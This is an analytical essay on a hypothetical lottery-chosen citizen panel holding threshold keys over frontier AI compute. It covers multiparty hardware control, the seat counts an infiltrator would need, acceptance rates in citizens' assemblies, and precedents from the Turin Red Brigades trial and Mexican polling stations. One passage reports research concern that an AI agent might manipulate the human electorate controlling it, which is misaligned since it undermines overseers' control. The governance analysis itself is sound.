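# Refusal, self-selection and infiltration when citizens are drawn by lot to hold keys over AI compute

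## What the panel would do and how its members would be drawn

A citizen keyholder panel is a hypothetical body of ordinary people, picked by lottery, whose approval a data centre would need before running certain dangerous computations. Each member, or keyholder, would have a cryptographic key, and a computation would start only when enough members had used their keys to approve it. The idea combines sortition, which means choosing people for a public role by lottery, with the governance of AI through the hardware it runs on. When a lottery picks people for a citizens' assembly (a body that deliberates on a policy question and makes recommendations), most of them decline, so those who serve have partly chosen themselves. This self-selection makes an assembly somewhat less representative, and on a keyholder panel it could also give keys to people who want them for their own purposes.

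### What the keys would unlock

"Compute" is short for computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it with data and algorithms as one of the three technical inputs to an AI system. Frontier compute is the amount that the most capable models of the day require, often thousands of specialised chips linked together in a large data centre. Training, when a model learns from vast quantities of data, needs more compute than any other part of development. Running the finished model, known as inference, can also take a great deal when many copies run at once.

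Chips are a practical target for regulators because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. An inspector can find a large data centre, a supplier can refuse to sell to it, and an engineer can count the operations it performs.

Sastry and colleagues propose multiparty control, which would divide a metaphorical "start switch" among several parties. Manufacturers would modify AI chips and their software so that a job begins only after every required party has signed it cryptographically. The scheme would cover only the riskiest training runs and inference jobs. It would prevent any single actor from taking a step that harms everyone else, and one person's error or malice would no longer be enough to cause a disaster. The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that opens only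 when more than one authorised person takes part. Sastry and colleagues call the AI version speculative and think that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

At present a developer can make such decisions alone. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, gives the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 held back its most capable model from general release and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one private firm decided it with no public deliberation and no structure to hold the firm to account.

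If every keyholder must sign, one lost key or one refusal can block a job. The usual remedy is a threshold, which lets any *t* of the *n* keyholders approve it. Each approving member signs the request with a private key, and the hardware starts the job only once it has valid signatures from *t* members. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same principle to the rules built into a chip, which could change only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, authorised it.

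None of this is close to working. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and put multiparty control in the lowest class. Multiparty control has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to select the signatories, or what should happen when one fails to answer. A lock of this kind would probably also need on-chip metering, for which Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development and a further 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use.

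There are also objections of principle, several of which Sastry and colleagues raise. Multiparty control disperses power in one sense, but it also gives a great deal of power to anyone with a veto, and well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable projects along with harmful ones. The compute needed to reach any given level of capability also falls each year, so restricting the largest data centres would hold back the newest capabilities better than last year's. Keyholders would also need information about a training run to judge it. Some of that information may be commercially or personally sensitive, and any keyholder could leak it. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it, might reduce how much keyholders need to be told, though that remains a research question.

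### How near existing proposals come

Most writers on multiparty control envisage institutions as the keyholders. Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) refers to consensus among multiple independent entities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a range of options for who could set a chip's rules, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a mutual veto in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute. States would seldom use that veto, and its value would be the bargaining power it gave to countries that had fallen behind.

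The nearest thing to a panel of affected people is the design in *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026). People with a stake in an AI agent that is already in use contribute a special currency, some to keep it running and some to halt it. The mechanism scores each side by adding up the square roots of its contributions and squaring the total, which favours broad support over wealth. Five supporters who give 4 units each, 20 in total, score (5 × 2)² = 100, while a single objector who gives 36 scores only 36. If the supporters' score is high enough, both in itself and relative to the objectors', and the agent falls within certified safety limits, the system issues a signed licence for a fixed amount of compute. Chandra and colleagues stress that whoever holds the signing key is the real authority, and one option they list is a group of stakeholder representatives, a minimum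 number of whom must sign together.

That design is close to the panel in its mechanism, but much less close in how it chooses people. Participants are entirely self-selected, coming forward because they have an interest, and there is no lottery. The design also leaves out catastrophic and irreversible harm, the kind that would justify a lock on frontier compute. Chandra and colleagues say their central unsolved problem is that the AI agent might manipulate the human electorate that controls it. A panel of citizens would face the same danger from any system whose fate it decided.

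Other writers begin from the lottery. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three "constitutions", the documents in which AI companies set out the values their models should follow. Federal procurement would then require a model to follow one of the three, though a company could decline and give up the contracts. The council would therefore have real influence over how models behave, but its members would hold no keys and have no say over whether a particular training run goes ahead.

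One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that the public set the rules for AI and recommends citizens' assemblies as perhaps the most powerful tool for doing so. Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* sketches parallel juries on different parts of the problem, including one for safety review, and another jury to resolve conflicts. Stanger recounts that in 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs recruited 447 people by text-message lottery to deliberate online about deepfake investment scams. Their role was advisory, and the government took up their concerns in anti-fraud legislation. A limited search found no proposal that gives keys over AI compute to citizens chosen by lot.

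Vergne also claims that random selection "shields against capture". Whether it does depends a good deal on which lottery one has in mind.

### A direct draw and a draw in two stages

In a pure lottery, the organisers draw the panel directly from the adult population, and everyone they draw serves. Each adult has the same chance of a seat, and nobody can improve their odds by being keen to serve. Partisans get seats in proportion to their share of the population, apart from chance variation.

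Political theorists tend to praise this version, but *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) calls it idealised because many people will not agree to take part. Organisers of real assemblies first invite a large random sample of the population. Those who say yes form the volunteer pool, and the acceptance rate is their share of everyone invited, including people who never reply. A selection algorithm then draws the panel at random from the pool, subject to quotas, which set a minimum and a maximum number of seats for people with some characteristic. In one of the paper's examples, a panel of 100 must include between 20 and 23 people with a college degree and exactly 50 women.

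Quotas correct for the skew among volunteers. a16z crypto's *Algorithms for fair, manipulation-robust, and transparent sortition* notes that organisers usually cannot compel anyone to take part, so a uniform lottery would reproduce the bias in who opts in. If graduates volunteer at twice the rate of other people, a quota on education brings their share of the seats back down. Organisers can set this quota because they can ask volunteers about their education and compare the answers with a census. They have no such data on who intends to abuse a key. A 45-year-old saboteur from a mid-sized town fills the quotas for age and region as well as anyone else. Volunteers can also lie about the characteristics that organisers do record.

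The random draw in the second stage still gives some protection. De Azevedo and Gölz note an argument from the philosophy of sortition that an unpredictable result makes bribery harder, because a briber cannot tell in advance whom to approach. The draw protects less against someone who was hostile before the invitation arrived, since nobody needs to bribe that person, who only has to accept and wait for the draw.

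### How many seats an attacker needs

A hostile keyholder may be a committed partisan, who accepts a seat to advance a fixed aim on the matter to be decided and acts independently, or a planted agent, who secretly takes direction from an outside party. Capture means that hostile keyholders have enough seats to do harm, and the number they need depends on the harm.

Consider a hypothetical panel, which nobody has proposed, in a country with 250 million adults. The organisers send 20,000 invitations at random, so each adult has a 1 in 12,500 chance of receiving one. They fill 21 seats from the people who volunteer, and 14 members must approve before the compute is unlocked.

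An attacker needs one seat to leak what the panel has learned, 8 to block a request, and 14 to authorise a run against the wishes of everyone else. Eight seats are enough to block because the other 13 members cannot reach 14 approvals. With *n* seats and a threshold of *t* approvals, a blocking group needs *n* − *t* + 1 seats and an authorising group needs *t*, so the two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, here 22. Raising the threshold from 14 to 16 makes a rogue approval harder but shrinks the blocking group from 8 to 6. Adding seats can make both blocking and rogue approval harder, but more people would then know the secrets.

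These numbers apply to attackers who get no help from honest members, but attackers will often get some. Five holders determined to refuse everything need only three sincere refusals from other members to block a request, while five determined to approve need nine of the remaining sixteen to approve as well. A member who loses interest and stops answering has the same effect as one who refuses, so a panel can block a request without any hostile members.

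The harms also differ in severity. A block leaves things as they were, and a new draw might undo it, although a useful project may suffer in the meantime. A leak is irreversible. A wrongful authorisation could be the worst harm, because the lock exists for computations with potentially catastrophic results. It also requires control of the most seats, which is a point in favour of a threshold.

Suppose that 1 per cent of adults would abuse a seat, all with the same aim. In a pure lottery, each of the 21 seats has a 1 in 100 chance of going to one of them. In the two-stage lottery, about 200 of the 20,000 invitations go to hostile people. If all 200 accept, but only one in twenty of the other 19,800 people does, the pool holds 200 hostile volunteers and 990 others. Hostile people then make up 17 per cent of the pool, compared with 1 per cent of the population. The 1 per cent and the acceptance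 rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out quotas.

| How the panel is drawn | At least 1 hostile holder (leak) | At least 8 (block) | At least 14 (authorise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure lottery, everyone drawn serves | 19% | about 2 in 100 billion | about 1 in 10²³ |
| Two stages, with the invented acceptance rates | 98% | about 1.5% | about 1 in 2.7 million |

A leaker is a real possibility under the pure lottery and close to certain under the two-stage lottery. A blocking group is hardly worth planning for under the pure lottery, but a designer would have to take the risk seriously under the two-stage one. Authorisation by a hostile group is remote under both. The assumption of a common aim may make the second row look worse than it is, since some partisans would want every run stopped and others every run approved. In a panel with five of each, any of the ten could leak, but neither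 group could block or authorise anything without votes from the other eleven members.

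## How many invited people accept

The worked example assumed that one in twenty ordinary people would accept an invitation, and the risk of capture depends heavily on that figure. Suppose again that all 200 hostile people who are invited accept. If only 2 per cent of the other 19,800 accept, hostile volunteers make up a third of the pool, and a random draw for 21 seats has about a 40 per cent chance of giving them the eight they need to block. At 4 per cent acceptance the chance falls to about 4 per cent, and at 11 per cent to about 1 in 6,000. Published acceptance rates for real processes vary even more, from 1 per cent to 55 per cent, partly because organisers count different things.

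### What a published rate counts

Many people who answer an invitation never volunteer, and some volunteers never turn up. The fullest record of these losses comes from British Columbia, where the provincial government convened an assembly on the electoral system in 2004. Lubensky and Carson recount in *choose me* that the organisers first wrote to 15,800 people, 200 in each of 79 electoral districts. Most districts produced too few replies, so the organisers sent more letters, bringing the total to 23,034. In all, 1,715 people responded, or 7.4 per cent, the rate scholars usually quote for this assembly.

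The organisers then asked 1,441 of the 1,715 to regional meetings to hear what the work involved. Of these, 964 came, and 50 of them declined at that point. The remaining 914, or 4 per cent of those originally invited, agreed knowing what the work involved and went into the draw for 158 seats. The figure rises to 4.7 per cent if the 274 people who replied but were not asked to a meeting would have behaved like the others. These lower figures are the better guide for a keyholder panel, because nobody should enter that draw without knowing what a key commits them to.

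The gap was wider at the British Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in 2017. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 (55 per cent) expressed interest in principle and 1,155 (23 per cent) agreed to enter the pool. An organiser could truthfully publish either percentage as the acceptance rate.

Other organisers count attendance. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) covers three Belgian processes ("mini-public" is the umbrella term for assemblies, juries and similar bodies chosen by lot). The largest, a one-day national event called the G1000, aimed to gather 1,000 people in 2011 and drew 704. The paper gives rates of about 3 per cent for all three, defined as attendance divided by the number of people contacted. But the figure for one of them, the Climate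 Citizens Parliament, matches the 75 people who volunteered after 2,500 letters were sent. Only 45 people took part, which would be 1.8 per cent.

Acceptance rates also use different denominators. Jacquet notes that some are based on the letters sent, some on the people reached by phone, and some on the people who took part in an earlier survey. People who have already answered a survey are more cooperative than average, so a rate based on them will look high compared with one based on letters.

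For some large assemblies, the numbers of invitations and seats are easy to find, but the number of volunteers is not. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 letters and selected 110 people, according to The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality*. That is 0.4 selected members per 100 letters, but the organisers decided how many members they wanted, and far more people may have been willing. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) records that the German assembly on nutrition used 20,000 letters, the same number as in the worked example.

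Germany's citizens' assembly on democracy allows a slightly better inference. Its organisers explain in Bürgerrat Demokratie's *How sortition works* that they wanted 160 members and planned 5,333 invitations, on the deliberately low assumption that 3 per cent of people would respond positively. Only 4,362 invitations went out, because some municipalities supplied no data. If the organisers filled all 160 seats, at least 3.7 per cent of the people invited must have accepted.

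| Process | Invited | Volunteered | Took part | Published rate, and what it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia (2004) | 23,034 | 1,715 replied; 914 entered the draw | 158 seats | 7.4%, replies | Lubensky and Carson |
| Netherlands, electoral reform | – | – | – | 6.2%, replies | Jacquet |
| Ontario, electoral reform | – | – | – | 5.7%, replies | Jacquet |
| G1000, Belgium (2011) | – | – | 704 | 3.0%, attendance | Jacquet |
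| G100, Belgium (2014) | 115, by phone | – | 3 | 2.6%, attendance | Jacquet |
| Climate Citizens Parliament, Belgium (2015) | 2,500 | 75 | 45 | 3.0%, volunteers | Jacquet |
| Assembly on Brexit, UK (2017) | 5,000 | 1,155 | – | 23%, volunteers; 55%, interest in principle | Spada and Peixoto |
| Climate Assembly UK (2019–20) | 30,000 | – | 110 seats | – | The Conversation |
| Assembly on democracy, Germany | 4,362 | – | 160 seats planned | 3%, planning assumption | Bürgerrat Demokratie |

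A dash marks a number that the source does not give.

When few people accept, organisers may fill the places by other means, as happened at the G100, a weekend event in the small municipality of Grez-Doiceau. Volunteers phoned 115 randomly chosen numbers, and three of the people they called took part. The other 44 participants came through friends, family and advertisements. This did little harm to a discussion of the municipality's future, but on a keyholder panel it would mean abandoning the lottery and giving most of the keys to people who had come forward or been brought along by someone else.

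### The figure of 15 per cent, and a range to plan with

Several non-profit organisations that draw citizens by lot told Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues that typically 2 to 5 per cent of the people they contact are willing to take part (*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, 2020).

The largest collection of figures also shows that few people accept. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, keeps a crowdsourced dataset of deliberative processes. When Spada and Peixoto consulted it in July 2024, 343 cases had a usable acceptance rate. The median was 4 per cent, nine in ten cases were below 11 per cent, and only four were above 40 per cent. The data are rough, however. About half the entries have no rate, and Spada and Peixoto discarded one entry with a rate of 367 per cent and 26 with a rate of zero. They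 also doubt that the remaining figures are comparable, for the reasons the Brexit assembly illustrates. If organisers with low rates are less inclined to report them, the true median is even lower.

The Conversation gives a much higher average of 15 per cent, with a range of 4 to 30 per cent, and cites a 2017 study in the *European Journal of Political Research*. Jacquet's article fits that description but does not contain this average.

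He does quote eight rates in his review of earlier work. The lowest is 1 per cent, for the American events AmericaSpeaks and CaliforniaSpeaks. The assemblies on electoral reform in Ontario, the Netherlands and British Columbia had rates between 5.7 and 7.4 per cent. British citizens' juries and Deliberative Polls (events at which a random sample of people discuss an issue and answer a survey before and after) both had rates of about 20 per cent, a set of eleven Spanish citizens' juries averaged 29.7 per cent, and the Australian Citizens' Parliament reached 30 per cent. The simple mean of the eight is 15 per cent, which may be how the average arose, although the match could be a coincidence. If the average did come from these rates, the bottom of the range would be 1 per cent, not 4.

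If the average did arise in this way, it is a poor guide for a designer, because it gives a set of local juries the same weight as a province-wide assembly and mixes all the ways of counting described above. Several of the high rates are also old. The sources for the British juries and the Deliberative Polls date from 1994 and 1998.

Part of the gap between 4 and 15 per cent probably reflects real differences between the processes. Practitioners told Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who wrote the OECD's 2020 report on deliberative processes, that the response depends on the size of the population, how much people care about the issue, and how much time the organisers ask for. It also depends on how the invitation is worded, who signs it, and whether it comes by post, phone or email. Some of the local juries with high rates dealt with disputed policies that closely affected the people invited. Deliberative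 Polls usually pay their participants. Spada and Peixoto (2023) add, in *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations*, that short events often do better and that a very controversial topic can bring the rate above 20 per cent, as Brexit did.

None of these advantages is enough by itself. The G1000 lasted one day, and its recruiters phoned people and called back those who hesitated. The G100 was local and lasted a weekend. The Climate Citizens Parliament took three weekends and recruited by letter. All three had acceptance rates of about 3 per cent, and none offered payment in its invitation. Three cases, counted inconsistently, cannot show which factor matters most, but they suggest that a short event or a phone call is not enough to secure a high acceptance rate. The Australian Citizens' Parliament had a high rate despite being a national process.

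A keyholder panel would recruit nationally, probably by letter, for a long and technical task, so its acceptance rate belongs with those at the low end. A reasonable plan would assume that 4 per cent of invited people accept, with 2 to 5 per cent as the likely range and 11 per cent as an optimistic case. The rate could be as high as the one for Brexit if AI becomes as divisive as Brexit was, but a designer should not count on that, and the extra volunteers might be the people with the strongest views.

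In the worked example, 4 per cent of 20,000 invitations gives 800 volunteers, with a likely range of 400 to 1,000. If people then dropped out at the rate seen in British Columbia, where 63 per cent of those asked to a meeting remained in the draw, about 500 of the 800 would be left. That is about 24 candidates for each of the 21 seats, so filling the panel would be easy even in a bad year. The problem with a low acceptance rate is that it skews the pool, since different groups decline at different rates, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes.

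### Why people say no

Few researchers have asked people why they decline. Jacquet got the phone numbers of everyone who had not taken part in the three Belgian processes he studied from the organisers. He called people at random, and 56.7 per cent agreed to talk to him. From these he chose a mix of ages, sexes and occupations, and he kept interviewing until he heard no new reasons. Between November 2014 and February 2016 he did 34 interviews, ten about the G1000, ten about the G100 and fourteen about the Climate Citizens Parliament. Each lasted between 45 minutes and two hours. He developed his categories of reasons from the transcripts instead of starting with a list.

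The method is useful for finding people's reasons, but it is a poor way to measure how common each one is. Eighteen of the 34 people had been to university, and all 34 agreed to give a researcher up to two hours of their time, which many people who ignore an invitation would not do. Jacquet did not intend the sample to be representative.

He found six reasons, and several people had more than one. Three came up often:

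- **Private life came first.** A mother of three barely saw her husband during the week and kept weekends for the family. Some self-employed people felt that work took precedence as a matter of principle, whether or not they needed the money.
- **The date clashed with something else**, such as a wedding, a class or a relative in hospital. Some of these people were sorry to miss the event, while others admitted they were glad of the excuse.
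- **The event seemed unlikely to change anything.** One businessman looked up the G1000 online to see what leverage it had, found none, and declined.

The other three reasons for refusing came up less often. Some people didn't feel competent to take part. A construction worker, for example, would have given his opinion on a new roundabout but not on how to organise social security. Others disliked groups or feared speaking in public, including a retired man whose audience had once mocked him at a local meeting. The last group distrusted politics altogether and saw any consultation as a trick by the people in charge.

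In an American experiment that Jacquet cites, Neblo and colleagues (2010) asked people with little interest in deliberating to choose their reasons from a list. The four they chose most often were not knowing enough, being too busy, disliking conflict, and expecting no binding decision. These overlap considerably with the reasons Jacquet lists, which suggests that his findings are not specific to Belgium. Neither list includes danger, which people invited to be keyholders might have reason to consider.

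### What a key would change

Lack of time would probably be a bigger obstacle for keyholders than for people invited to the processes in the OECD's collection, which on average meet for 3.7 days over less than seven weeks. Keyholders would have to understand each request and remain reachable for as long as they held a key, which could be years.

Self-doubt would probably grow as well. The construction worker who felt unqualified to discuss social security would hardly feel better equipped to judge whether a training run was dangerous. In *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, Ballangé (2025) studied the citizens' panels of the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe and found that inequalities of education, gender and social background often grow when mini-publics move to a regional or transnational scale, especially when the subject is complex. A panel on frontier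 compute would combine large scale with a complex subject, so self-doubt could deter some groups from volunteering more than others.

There is also little reason to expect a key to win over people who distrust politics. The organisers of the G1000 and the G100 stressed their independence from the political parties and the state, but Jacquet's most alienated interviewees did not notice. Such people would have some grounds to suspect a key-holding scheme, since experts or AI companies would prepare the requests and the citizens might look like a rubber stamp.

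Whether dates and meetings would still be a problem depends on how the panel works. If members could study a request at home and sign it within a fortnight, a commitment such as a wedding would no longer prevent them from taking part, though urgent requests would still cause conflicts. Signing alone would also suit people who dislike groups, unless members first had to argue the case together. One woman Jacquet interviewed avoided public gatherings but often signed petitions online. A panel of 21 might be less intimidating than a hall of 1,000, but Jacquet noticed no difference between events planned for 45 people and for 1,000, and he did not study very small ones.

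Of the reasons people give for refusing, holding a key would most weaken the belief that participation changes nothing. Assemblies usually only advise, but a fourteenth keyholder's vote would start a computation, so the businessman who wanted leverage would have it. The effect on acceptance might still be modest. The sceptics Jacquet interviewed wanted some assurance that the discussion would reach the outside world, and none had insisted on direct influence over policy. A well-publicised advisory body could also give that assurance. A panel that received one request a year, or that officials could overrule, might seem as pointless to them as the G1000 did.

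The evidence from other assemblies is mixed. One contributor to *How representative is it really?*, a published correspondence on sortition, attributes Ireland's acceptance rates of above 10 per cent to public confidence that assemblies there affect decisions. Spada and Peixoto are sceptical. In the OECD data, the two Irish assemblies have rates of 10 and 7.5 per cent, while an assembly in Georgia reached 44 per cent and one in Bologna 17.5 per cent. Neither Georgia nor Italy had much previous experience of assemblies, so a reputation for impact cannot be the only thing that raises acceptance. Real power might also attract people who would have ignored an advisory assembly but want a say over AI for a purpose they already have in mind, so a higher acceptance rate would not necessarily mean a safer pool.

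## What danger and burden do to acceptance

The usual acceptance rates of 2 to 5 per cent come from assemblies that give advice, meet for a few days and expose their members to little danger. A keyholder would control, perhaps for years, part of something that other people might badly want to start or stop. Evidence about people in that position is thin, but two public duties assigned by lottery come closer to it than an assembly does. In Turin in the 1970s, a court called up ordinary citizens to judge the leaders of a terrorist group whose members were still killing people connected with the trial. Mexico's electoral authority picks citizens from the electoral roll to run polling stations, some of them in places with violent crime.

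### The Turin trial

The Red Brigades were an armed far-left group in Italy. Hof recounts in *Der Prozess gegen den „historischen Kern" der Brigate Rosse in Turin* that the trial of 46 defendants, which opened on 17 May 1976, at first looked like a formality. The police had arrested two of the group's leaders, Renato Curcio and Alberto Franceschini, in 1974, and by the end of 1975 fewer than a dozen members were still at large. Italian law required six lay judges, citizens chosen by lot to sit beside the professional judges.

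The defendants denied that the court had authority over them and threatened to kill any lawyer who agreed to defend them. In June 1976 the Red Brigades shot dead Francesco Coco, the chief prosecutor of Genoa. According to Time magazine, one of the defendants announced in court that the group had killed him. The court could not find enough lawyers or lay judges, and it postponed the trial to 3 May 1977.

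Five days before that date, the Red Brigades killed Fulvio Croce, the 76-year-old head of the Turin bar association, who had been looking for a lawful way for the trial to continue. Many citizens then reported sick to avoid serving, and only four were willing to sit. The presiding judge, Guido Barbaro, adjourned the trial indefinitely. He called it a "defeat of the State", a phrase that six senators repeated that month in a bill to change the court's jurisdiction (Crollalanza, Abbadessa and colleagues, 1977, *Modifica della competenza della Corte d'assise*).

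The Red Brigades had stopped the trial without placing any sympathisers among the lay judges. They killed a prosecutor and a lawyer, which frightened enough people out of serving. The same method would work against a keyholder panel. In the worked example, 14 of 21 members must approve a run, so eight empty seats block it as surely as eight hostile holders. An attacker who frightens volunteers away doesn't need the lottery to select any sympathisers.

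The Italian government also had to keep defendants from going free while there was no jury, because they could be held for only so long before a verdict. On 30 April 1977 the justice minister issued a decree that let the courts extend detention when a shortage of lay judges or lawyers held up a trial. The designer of a keyholder panel would similarly have to decide what happens while seats are empty. If the compute stays locked, nobody can exploit a shortage of members to start a dangerous run, but anyone who wants all runs stopped gains from intimidation.

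The trial reopened on 9 March 1978, after a long civic campaign in its support. Trade unions and the Communist Party held public meetings, handed out leaflets and collected signatures. Hof reports over 150,000 signatures by 8 March. La Porta di Vetro (2020) gives more than 300,000, perhaps because it includes later ones. It also counts over 1,400 events between 1976 and 1978, including more than 350 factory assemblies. Public opinion had also hardened against terrorism, especially after Carlo Casalegno was murdered in November 1977. He was the deputy editor of the Turin newspaper *La Stampa* and had repeatedly called for the trial to continue.

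Some right-wing members of parliament wanted to abolish lay judges or require fewer of them. Their opponents answered that the constitution gives the people a part in the administration of justice. The government decided to make the jury easier to fill. Its decree of 14 February 1978 increased the number of lay judges so that a court could quickly replace anyone who dropped out, let substitutes step in for people who failed to appear, and raised the pay. When the trial reopened, 14 citizens came forward.

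### What the Turin numbers can show

The number of willing citizens may have risen from four to fourteen because the court called more people, rather than because attitudes changed. *Il processo alle Brigate Rosse* (Papa, 2017), written by one of the defence lawyers at the trial, records 134 "defections" among the lay judges over several sessions before the court had its jury. Measuring the change in willingness would require the number of people called on each occasion, which none of these figures gives. The campaign, the higher pay and the change in public opinion also came at about the same time, so their effects cannot be separated.

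The acceptance rate for 1978 can only be estimated, because the counts are incomplete. If the court called 148 people, the 134 who defected and the 14 who accepted, the rate was about 9 per cent. Papa describes six lay judges in the courtroom with three alternates seated behind them, and if only those nine accepted, the rate was about 6 per cent. The true rate could be lower if Papa's 134 leaves out people whom the court excused for good reason.

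Either rate is higher than the 4 per cent typical of a citizens' assembly, even though serving might have got a juror killed, probably because the rates count different things. Assembly rates include everyone who throws the letter away. Citizens called to a court had a legal duty to respond, although Papa says the authorities took only light measures against those who got out of it. A fair test of the effect of danger would compare Turin with ordinary Italian trials of the same period. The Turin trial is also weak evidence about other trials. Time described six jurors in Milan "nervously" taking their oaths to try Curcio and four confederates, so courts could sometimes form a jury to judge the Red Brigades.

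People also refused for reasons other than fear. Hof notes that many Italians deeply distrusted the state after years of scandals, and the magazine *L'Espresso* headlined an article in May 1977 "Non è solo per paura" ("It is not only out of fear"). Many of the lawyers also believed that the defendants should be free to defend themselves. Papa counts 55 defections among the lawyers, in addition to 210 advance requests to be excused, before 19 agreed to serve. Those figures include both refusals from fear and refusals on principle, and a keyholder panel could face both. Some people might refuse a key because they thought that nobody should authorise such computations at all.

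At least 150,000 people signed the petition in support of the trial, but the court still went through 134 defections before it found its lay judges. Serving meant months under guard, a much greater burden than signing. A poll in which most people approved of citizen keyholders would therefore be very weak evidence of how many would accept a key.

The people who did serve faced both danger and a heavy workload. The hearings ran until 23 June 1978 in a converted barracks, with machine guns trained from the windows of a neighbouring building. The court deliberated for more than 100 hours, longer than any Italian court before it. A week after the trial reopened, the Red Brigades kidnapped Aldo Moro, a former prime minister, and the defendants celebrated in court. The group later killed him. Enough lay judges stayed for the court to reach a verdict, even though the danger had grown since they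 agreed to serve.

Protection was also a burden. Papa writes that the police insisted on escorting the lawyers. Two or three plain-clothes officers followed about thirty metres behind a lawyer's car on the way to the hearings, and he thought the lawyer's car could serve as bait for attackers. The lay judges kept their escorts for some time after the verdict. Friends asked both groups why on earth they had agreed. *L'Espresso* celebrated the fourteen citizens in a long article but withheld their names to protect them from reprisals. Keyholders would probably want the same anonymity, although a secret panel is harder for the public to check.

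### The party leader on the jury

One well-known lay judge was Adelaide Aglietta, the secretary of the Radical Party, a small party that campaigned for civil liberties and better prison conditions. Rissone (2013) says that the lottery picked her after almost a hundred citizens had refused, and that she accepted despite death threats. His article, which marks the naming of a street after her, gives no source for the number. The number is compatible with Papa's total of 134 defections, since the court could have reached her name before it finished selecting the jury. Rissone also credits her acceptance with making the jury possible, which overstates her role if fourteen people came forward.

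Aglietta's case is consistent with the idea that danger drives away ordinary people and leaves the politically committed, but it is very weak evidence for it. Very few people lead a national party, so the lottery reached one of them by luck. To know whether committed people were overrepresented, a researcher would need the politics of the others who accepted and of those who refused. The campaign might have skewed the jury in another direction. Its organisers were Communists and trade unionists, and their own supporters were probably the most likely to hear the appeal and act on it, though that is a guess.

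Aglietta's politics also fit poorly with the idea of a hostile volunteer. Her party, the Radicals, had accused the government of acting for show when it extended detention in 1977, and opposed the decree that made the jury easier to fill. She nonetheless served on the jury that the government had worked to assemble. By Rissone's account, she also rejected the defendants' violence, which she called a denial of dialogue. She had strong political commitments, but there is no sign that she took the seat to force a particular verdict. A keyholder panel could attract both people like her and people determined to misuse a key, and an organiser could not tell them apart by their record of activism alone.

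### Polling stations in Mexico

Mexico's system is larger and more routine. According to J-PAL, a research centre that tests social programmes by experiment, recruiters visit citizens at home twice to check that they are eligible and to offer them a particular role as one of a precinct's four workers. About two months later the workers attend training, and the following month they run the voting, count the ballots and fill in the official results. If one of the four fails to appear, a trained substitute takes over. If the substitutes are also missing, the precinct takes untrained volunteers from the queue of voters.

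Several parts of this procedure would suit a keyholder panel. A recruiter at the door can explain a task that would look alarming in a letter, and can answer questions about it. Two visits also give people time to think before they commit. But people who accept can change their minds during the long gap between the offer and the work, which is why the procedure provides for substitutes.

Filling gaps with volunteers from the queue of voters makes sense in an election, which has to take place on the day. On a keyholder panel, the same practice would let anyone who wanted a key wait for a shortage and step forward. A panel can usually manage with an empty seat until the organisers have made another random draw, and it should do so.

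Data from Mexico could in principle show how danger affects refusal, which data from Turin cannot. Mexico recruits polling-station workers at the same time in many thousands of precincts, some peaceful and others violent, so researchers can compare refusals between them while controlling for differences in income or education. Francisco Cantú and Sandra Ley have studied recruitment and violence there. Any effect would need adjusting before it applied to keyholders, because a polling-station worker serves for a day and faces whatever danger exists in the neighbourhood, while a keyholder would serve for much longer and might become a target because of the role.

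According to J-PAL, researchers worked with the electoral institute to test different ways of recruiting and retaining workers for the 2017 state elections. The organisers of a keyholder panel could similarly try two versions of the invitation on random halves of their sample.

American evidence is more encouraging but less relevant. *Guardians at the Gates* (Stein, Burden and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the experienced poll workers it studied in the United States were willing to serve again, and that the main deterrent was having seen voters run into difficulties. These workers were not chosen by lot, and people who had found the job unbearable would already have left. The finding suggests that keyholders might stay if they felt the work was worthwhile, but it does not show how many people drawn by lot would agree to start.

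### A recruitment funnel for the key panel

A recruitment funnel counts how many people remain after each step between an invitation and a seat. The one below starts with 19,800 people, which is the 20,000 invited in the worked example minus the 200 who are hostile. The low case combines a poor response with a frightening description of the risks. In the high case, most volunteers regard the scheme as fairly safe.

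| Step | Low case | High case | Where the rates come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive an invitation | 19,800 | 19,800 | Worked example |
| Reply that they are willing | 2%, leaving 396 | 5%, leaving 990 | Reported range for ordinary assemblies |
| Remain after hearing about the workload | 50%, leaving 198 | 63%, leaving 624 | Low rate **assumed**; high rate from British Columbia |
| Remain after hearing about the dangers | 25%, leaving 50 | 80%, leaving 499 | Both **assumed** |
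| Would take the seat if drawn | 80%, leaving 40 | 95%, leaving 474 | Both **assumed** |

The workload step covers the length of service, the training and the need to remain reachable. The British Columbia assembly took a good deal of time and kept 63 per cent of people at this step. A keyholder's term could be longer, so the low case uses 50 per cent. This step may count some of the loss twice, since the 2 to 5 per cent that organisers report could already exclude people who would drop out once they knew what the work involved.

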